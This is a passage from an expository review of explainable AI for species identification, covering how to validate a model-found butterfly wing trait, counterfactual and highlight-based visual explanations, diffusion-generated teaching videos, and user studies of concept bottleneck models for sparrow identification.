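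This meets the main requirement for confirming a new visual sign, although the sign is in human tissue and predicts an outcome instead of identifying a species. L'Imperio and colleagues say that its biological meaning still needs work, as does consistent scoring more broadly. In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues compare it with a similar sign that pathologists had established by observation. Both signs involve fat cells near the tumour and are associated with poor outcomes. The agreement makes the new sign more credible but also shows that people could find something close to it without a model.

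None of the animal studies described above went this far. The white patch on the butterfly's wing still needs to be tested with new specimens, measurements and independent judges.

### How to confirm the white patch

The biologist should first search the literature, including old species descriptions, because a trait that is new to one specialist may already have a name. If the trait has no name, the biologist should write down a precise prediction before looking at any new specimens. For example, the prediction might be that the white patch covers a larger share of the forewing in *notabilis* than in *plesseni*, with a cut-off chosen from the original photographs. Changing the definition after seeing the new specimens would bring back the problem of searching until something fits.

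Researchers then need to test the prediction on specimens that were not used to train the autoencoder or rank its features. All photographs of one butterfly should be on the same side of this split, and ideally all butterflies from the same collecting trip should be too. With only 30 new specimens, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10% even if all of them fit the prediction.

Some of the new specimens should come from other museums and other cameras, because a classifier's accuracy can drop on a different kind of photograph. The plant-bug classifier of Knyshov and colleagues fell to 62% accuracy on photographs of live insects. The original differences may still be real, since a live insect may hide them. But if the white patch separates the subspecies in only one museum's photographs, it is more likely to reflect that museum's specimens or photographs than a real difference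 between the subspecies.

The biologist also has to rule out other differences between the two groups of specimens. The table lists hypothetical ways each could make the patch look larger in *notabilis*.

| Other difference | How it could mislead | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Males have larger patches, and most *notabilis* specimens are male | Compare the subspecies within each sex |
| Age | Older butterflies have lost the dark scales around the patch | Compare specimens with similar wear |
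| Place | The patch varies between valleys in both subspecies | Compare specimens from the same site |
| Preservation | Dark pigment has faded in the older collection | Compare specimens of similar date and storage |
| Camera | Brighter exposure spreads the edge of the patch | Photograph both subspecies again in one session |

An uneven sex ratio alone can make a trait seem to distinguish two subspecies. Suppose that in both subspecies, 90% of males and 10% of females have a large patch. If 80% of the *notabilis* specimens but only 20% of the *plesseni* specimens are male, 74% of the *notabilis* specimens and 26% of the *plesseni* specimens will have large patches. For a trait that is either present or absent, selectivity is the difference between these shares, which is 0.48. Within each sex, selectivity is zero, so the patch doesn't help tell the subspecies apart. Location is easier to control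 for in mimics than in many other animals, because a mimic usually lives alongside the species it resembles.

Next, the biologist should measure the patch itself, by tracing its outline on a photograph with a scale bar and dividing its area by that of the forewing. A reflectance reading would show whether the patch also differs in colour. Neither measurement uses the autoencoder, so the autoencoder's errors can't affect them. If the feature separates the subspecies but the area and colour don't, the feature is responding to something other than the patch as people see it.

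Finally, specialists should judge the patch without knowing which butterfly it came from. They could recognise the subspecies from the rest of the wing, so each should receive only a crop around the patch, marked with a code number. At least two specialists should work separately. Their agreement can be corrected for luck with Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

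If the specialists agree on 90% of the crops and would agree on 50% by chance, *κ* is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Agreement shows that people can recognise the patch consistently, and comparing their answers with the subspecies labels shows whether it is diagnostic. The set should also include crops from other parts of the wing, chosen by features with low selectivity. If the specialists separate the subspecies just as well from those crops, they are using another cue, such as the background colour of the wing.

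## Measuring whether the explanations help people

Blind judging can show that people are able to see a trait, but not that pointing it out makes anyone better at a task. Researchers have tested for four kinds of improvement.

| Outcome | How a study measures it |
|---|---|
| Predicting the model | People guess what the model will answer for a new image |
| Catching its mistakes | People see the model's answer and have to reject it when it is wrong |
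| Assisted accuracy | People identify the animal with the model's answer or explanation in front of them |
| Learning | People study explanations, then identify animals without them |

Accuracy with the model's help, the ability to catch its mistakes, and accuracy without it are separate measures, and a gain in one doesn't imply a gain in another. Suppose a birdwatcher identifies 70% of photographs alone and then uses a model that is right 80% of the time. By copying every answer, the birdwatcher reaches 80% but catches none of the model's mistakes, and returns to 70% without the model.

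Schrouff and colleagues' zebra experiment and Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment on the length of concept lists both measured how well people could predict the model's behaviour. The wolf and husky experiment came closest to measuring whether people catch mistakes, but the students in it judged the classifier as a whole rather than single answers. StylEx's attribute-matching test measured none of the four, because it only checked whether people could recognise an edit.

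People's opinions of explanations are a separate measure. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), users of a bird identification app tended to prefer matching crops of bird parts over lists of concepts, partly because the crops came with a box around the part. One user objected that very few species differ in their feet. In *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024), bird experts ranked explanations by how useful they were for telling two species apart. These opinions can improve a design, but people may like an explanation that leaves their accuracy unchanged.

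### Teaching with swapped patches

Several experiments on learning use explanations that compare two photographs. The method of Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, needs one photograph that a classifier assigns to species A and another that it assigns to species B. Their bird classifier turns each photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells, with a vector of activations for each cell. The method copies cells from the second grid into the first and runs the rest of the network on the result:

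*f*(edited) = (1 − *a*) ∘ *f*(A) + *a* ∘ *P f*(B)

Here *f*(A) and *f*(B) are the two grids, and *a* is a list with a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep. *P* rearranges the cells of the second photograph so that the chosen cell lines up with the one it replaces, and ∘ multiplies each cell by its entry in *a*.

The method tries all 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs of cells, keeps the swap that raises the log probability of B most, and repeats until the classifier answers B. It doesn't search for the smallest set of swaps that changes the answer because that would take too long. On CUB, the method needed an average of 7.4 swaps for random pairs of species and 5.3 for pairs with similar attributes. The viewer sees the swapped regions marked on both photographs. For a crested auklet and a red-faced cormorant, both marks fell on the beak, so the classifier would be more likely to answer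 "cormorant" if the auklet had the cormorant's beak.

To test learning, Goyal and colleagues recruited 26 graduate students in machine learning. Each short session covered two species, called Alpha and Bravo, with nine training photographs and five test photographs. When a student made a mistake in training, the student saw either the swapped regions, an ordinary heatmap or only a message that the answer was wrong. On the test, which offered no help, students averaged 78.8% after the swapped regions, 74.3% after heatmaps and 71.1% after the message alone.

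These differences are weak evidence. The researchers could be only 87% confident that the swapped regions beat plain feedback and 51% confident that they beat heatmaps, both below the usual standard of 95%. A smaller trial with people who knew no machine learning found a wider gap in the same direction (72.4% with the swapped regions and 61.7% without explanations), but it had only nine participants.

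### Highlighting what only one species has

Trying thousands of swaps is slow, and some swaps make little sense. In one of the examples that Goyal and colleagues published, the long legs of one bird replaced the head of another. Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, avoid the search by multiplying three heatmaps of the same photograph:

*d* = *h*(A) × [max *h*(B) − *h*(B)] × *h*(confidence)

The first map marks evidence for species A. The second subtracts each value in the map for species B from that map's highest value, so it is high where there is little evidence for B. The third marks the places that make the classifier confident. Each place's score is the product of its values in these three maps. Suppose the throat has values of 0.9 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.8 for confidence, the back has 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, and the highest value anywhere for B is 0.9. The throat scores 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.2)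 × 0.8 ≈ 0.50. The back scores zero, although it is strong evidence for A, because it has the highest value for B.

SCOUT then repeats the calculation on a photograph of species B with the roles reversed, which gives a pair of regions to compare. For a Laysan and a sooty albatross, it picked out the throat and bill, which are light on one bird and black on the other. SCOUT was more than 50 times as fast as the patch search on one network and more than 1,000 times as fast on another.

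Wang and Vasconcelos tested learning on the hooded warbler and the Kentucky warbler, which people can't separate by colour alone. At the start, all the learners answered "don't know" to 20 photographs. One group then studied ten pairs of photographs with everything outside the highlighted regions darkened, and averaged 95% when classifying 20 photographs without help. Learners who saw randomly chosen regions averaged 60%, and those who saw the whole photographs averaged 77%.

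The random regions are a valuable control because they show that a highlight has to fall in the right place to be useful. The comparison with whole photographs is more striking, since those learners saw everything the others saw and more. Hiding most of the bird apparently helped people notice the part that mattered. But these results cover only one pair of species, and the method would work especially well for a pair with an obvious difference in one small area.

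### Comparing the same body part

Someone who sees a wing marked on one bird and a beak on the other can't tell what to compare. Patch-swapping produces these mismatches because its search chooses swaps only by their effect on the classifier's output. Suppose a simplified classifier adds up the evidence for class B over class A from each part. In the first photograph, the wing contributes −3 and the beak −1, so the total is −4 and the answer is A. In the second, the wing contributes 1.5 and the beak 2. Replacing the first bird's wing with the second bird's wing raises the total to 0.5, but replacing it with the second bird's beak raises the total to 1, so the search pastes a beak where the wing was.

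Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, add a reward for swapping like with like. A second network, trained without labels, computes a vector *u* for every cell. The degree to which cell *i* of the first photograph matches cell *j* of the second is

match(*i*, *j*) = exp(*u*(*i*) · *u*(*j*) / 0.1) / Σ exp(*u*(*i*) · *u*(*k*) / 0.1)

where the sum runs over all cells *k* of the second photograph. The search then picks the swap with the highest value of

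log *p*(B) + 0.4 × log match(*i*, *j*)

In the example, the totals of 1 and 0.5 correspond to probabilities of 73% and 62% for B. If the wing matches the other wing at 0.8 and the beak at 0.1, the beak swap scores −1.23 and the wing swap scores −0.56, so the wing swap now ranks first. The matching network does not affect the classifier's answer, which still comes from the original model.

On CUB, the first swap fell on the same labelled part of both birds 39.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the original search. Part of that improvement came from letting the search choose among several photographs of species B. Most first swaps still paired different parts or missed the labelled parts.

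The teaching experiment was much broader than the earlier ones, with 25 paid online workers and 155 pairs of species. The workers knew the species only as "class A" and "class B". *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) also hid the names in a bird study, explaining that a name like "black and white warbler" reveals what to look for. For each pair of species, the workers studied ten pairs of photographs with everything blurred except the chosen regions, then classified ten test photographs without help.

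| Explanations | Random photographs | Photographs chosen to widen the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Vandenhende and colleagues | 80.5% | 82.1% |
| Goyal and colleagues | 76.7% | 64.3% |
| Wang and Vasconcelos | 77.4% | 62.8% |

The fair comparison is the first column, where the advantage is only three or four points. For the second, the researchers selected photographs on which their method matched body parts better than the others did. This selection exaggerates the usual benefit, but the results support the idea that mismatched parts hinder learning, because scores for the other two methods were well below their scores on random photographs.

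SCOUT's result also fell from 95% on one pair of warblers to 77.4% across 155 pairs. The set-ups differed in other ways, but the drop is a good reason not to judge a teaching method by a single pair. The larger study had no group that looked at whole photographs without explanations, so it ranks the three kinds of explanation but doesn't show that any of them works better than ordinary study.

### Turning a monarch into a viceroy

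Patches show where two species differ, but the learner has to work out how. A video of a butterfly of one species gradually changing into the other species shows how they differ, provided that little else changes. *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues, 2025) makes such videos with a diffusion model that generates an image from a CLIP vector instead of a written prompt.

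Their method, DIFFusion, has three steps. It first inverts the photograph, which means finding the noise from which the model would regenerate it. To do so, it produces noisy versions *x*(*t*) of the photograph for every step *t*, and works out what random part *z*(*t*) the model would need to get from each version to the next cleaner one:

*z*(*t*) = [*x*(*t* − 1) − *μ*(*x*(*t*), *c*)] / *σ*(*t*)

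Here *c* is the photograph's CLIP vector, *μ* is the model's prediction for the cleaner version, and *σ*(*t*) sets the amount of randomness at that step. Running the model with these values of *z* and the original *c* gives back the same butterfly.

DIFFusion then shifts the vector by the difference between the averages of the two categories:

*ĉ* = *c* + *ω* × [average(viceroys) − average(monarchs)]

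If the averages were (0.6, 0.7) for viceroys and (0.8, 0.5) for monarchs, the difference would be (−0.2, 0.2). With *ω* = 1, a monarch at (0.8, 0.6) would move to (0.6, 0.8). The model then regenerates the image from the saved noise, which preserves the individual's pose and surroundings, and the shifted vector, which changes its species. Starting the regeneration at a later, less noisy step preserves more of the original. When DIFFusion turned monarchs into viceroys, it added the black line across the wing that entomologists use to tell the two species apart.

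In the study, three groups of ten people each had three minutes to learn the difference between monarchs and viceroys. The first group studied unpaired photographs of the two species. The second watched videos, made with the best earlier editing method, in which photographs of one species changed into the other. The third watched DIFFusion's videos. Everyone then labelled 50 photographs, 25 of each species. On average, the photograph group labelled 61.6% correctly, the earlier-method group 62.8% and the DIFFusion group 87.8%. Nine of the ten people in the DIFFusion group scored above 80%.

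With 50 test photographs per person, a gain of 26 points is unlikely to be luck even in groups this small (*p* = 0.004). The middle group's results show that the video format alone did not help. On butterflies, one earlier method changed the answers of a set of test classifiers every time, as DIFFusion did, but the earlier methods' edits missed the line on the wing. An edit can therefore change a classifier's answer without showing people anything they can use.

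DIFFusion, however, computes its shift from labelled photographs, so its videos show how the photographs of the two species differ, whatever the cause, and don't explain a classifier. When Chiquier and colleagues turned squirreltail, a wild rye of dry places, into a species from humid places, the background changed more than the plant. A learner could learn to recognise the habitat instead of the plant from such a video and still do well on test photographs with the same habitats. Testing people on photographs from another source would reveal this, and a second test some weeks later would show how much they retain from three minutes of study.

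### Identifying sparrows with a model's help

Measuring assisted accuracy requires a different kind of experiment, in which the help stays on the screen while people classify. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) had 342 people each classify ten photographs as Le Conte's sparrow or Savannah sparrow. They assigned each person to one of four levels of help: none, the model's label, the label with its concepts, or the label with concepts that the person could switch on and off to see whether the label changed.

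The model was a concept bottleneck with six concepts, including "striped chest", "white throat" and "warm-colored eyebrow". For every participant, it classified eight photographs correctly and two incorrectly. Participants received no feedback on their answers.

| Help | All ten photographs | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
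| Label and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |

Bogani and colleagues report all of these figures except the three marked "about". Those were calculated from the other two columns and could be off by four or five points because of rounding.

The two groups with concepts did significantly better than the group without help. The label alone did not produce a significant gain, but neither concept group did significantly better than the label group. The experiment therefore shows that a label with concepts helps, but not how much the concepts add to the label. Anyone who copied all the model's labels would have scored 80%, so people and model together barely outperformed the model alone.

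The last column shows whether people caught the model's mistakes. On the photographs that the model got wrong, people with any kind of help seem to have done worse than people who worked alone, and showing them the concepts does not seem to have prevented this. Each person saw only two such photographs and none of these differences was significant, but the pattern is what one would expect if people mostly followed the label.

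Failed attention checks also removed 130 people from the unaided group, compared with 66 from the other three groups combined. Those who remained in the unaided group may have been unusually attentive, which would make the model's benefit look smaller than it is. Late in recruitment, the researchers stopped assigning people at random so they could fill the groups evenly, but the results were the same without the participants assigned this way.

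### What people did with the editable concepts

People used the switches to change 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. They identified the bird correctly 88% of the time when they changed at least one concept for a photograph, compared with 79% when they changed none.

However, 30 of the 86 people in this group never used the concept controls. Without them, the group's accuracy was 86%, significantly better than the label group's 79% (*p* = 0.049), and its accuracy on the model's mistakes rose from 60% to 65%. This result needs caution because people who use the controls may simply be more careful, and the groups being compared were no longer formed at random. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the improvement, because removing the people who never intervened brought no similar improvement in their other study. In that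 study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent and scored 76% unaided, 81% with the label and 83% with either form of concepts.

Other studies provide less evidence on whether changing concepts helps. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a blackjack task with 13 people per group. According to Bogani and colleagues, the results gave some support to interaction, particularly when the model was less accurate, but there was no group without help. A second test with dermatology experts had no group that saw only labels, so it couldn't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of the model's answer.

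### Why some explanations help more than others

People who already do well have less to gain from explanations. In the DIFFusion study, learners who started from ordinary photographs scored 61.6% on butterflies and 78.6% on two types of simulated black hole. The videos raised these scores by 26 and 12 points. People who feel sure of an answer also have little reason to consult an explanation. Bogani and colleagues found that people chose the highest confidence rating for 25% of the emails but only 12% of the sparrows.

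A task can also be too hard. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) lists the birds for which people most often accepted a model's wrong answer. With one model, 21 people accepted "western gull" for a California gull, and with another, 17 accepted "common tern" for a Forster's tern. For species this similar, an explanation that points to the wing or the bill may only show that the two birds look alike.

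The concept also has to be easy to see. The sparrow photographs made this easier than usual, because the researchers chose only photographs that showed all six concepts and checked the labels by hand. Two annotators agreed on 90% of the concept labels for the sparrows, compared with 74% for the emails, where concepts such as "operational tone" were matters of opinion. In ordinary photographs, grass or the bird's pose often hides the chest, so the user can't check whether it is striped.

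The form of the explanation affects this too. In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) flashed explanations of facial expressions for a fraction of a second and asked people which expression each one conveyed. Longer viewing improved the answers for photographs, outlines and sketches but not for plain heatmaps. The study measured how well people could read the explanations rather than any of the four outcomes, but an explanation that people can't read is unlikely to improve those outcomes.

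Bogani and colleagues limited their model to six concepts because people struggle with long lists. They warn that telling many species apart would usually take more concepts, so the result for two sparrows may not apply to larger sets of species. *Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me* (2021) similarly ranks image regions and shows only the first few. Its participants had matched a bird to a photograph of the wrong species, and the regions helped them correct the match. This gain in assisted accuracy is rather specific, since every participant was reconsidering a wrong answer.

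### Persuasive explanations that are wrong

An explanation can raise trust without improving understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) makes this distinction and reviews earlier studies of how explanation quality affects people's performance. In one study, wrong explanations lowered classification accuracy, particularly among non-experts. In another, on architectural styles, wrong explanations also made people worse at the task when they later worked without the model's help. A third, on image classification, found no relationship between automatic measures of explanation quality and how well people and the model performed together. People often succeeded even when the heatmap located the evidence poorly, which suggests that they could recognise the images without it. The 2026 paper points out that lower accuracy with the model's help could come from a change in trust or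 reliance rather than a misunderstanding of the model.

Whether people can see the error probably makes a difference. In the sparrow study, Bogani and colleagues looked at photographs where the model identified the species correctly but got some concepts wrong. Among people who could only read the concepts, each additional error multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.72, which would lower a score of 90% to about 87%. Errors had almost no effect on the accuracy of people who could edit the concepts. The decline in the first group could be due to chance, but the difference between the groups was statistically significant. Seeing errors may therefore lead people to reject a correct answer, and being able to fix them may prevent this.

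The trust questionnaire gave similar results. Overall trust did not differ significantly between people who saw concepts and people who saw only labels. But those who edited the concepts were less inclined to agree that the system could outperform a novice. This suggests that showing concepts does not automatically make people more trusting, at least when they can compare the concepts with a clear photograph.

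A wrong explanation is more dangerous when it agrees with the wrong answer. As the tests on altered birds showed, a bottleneck can output the usual attributes of the species it has predicted instead of those in the picture. If such a model misclassifies a Savannah sparrow as a Le Conte's sparrow, it may also list the typical marks of a Le Conte's sparrow, which will all seem to support the mistake. A user who doesn't know the birds, or can't see the chest clearly, has no reason to object. This problem was less likely in the sparrow study because its concept detectors had been trained without photographs of either species.

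A direct test would keep the model's labels the same and replace some explanations with ones taken from other photographs. If people trusted the model just as much with the replaced explanations, their trust would not depend on whether the explanation was correct. The test should record people's accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong answers, since a persuasive explanation could raise accuracy when the model is right and lower it when the model is wrong. Wang and Vasconcelos used a similar control in testing how well people learn, highlighting random parts of the warblers without telling the learners. The random highlights also looked like explanations, but people learned far less from them.
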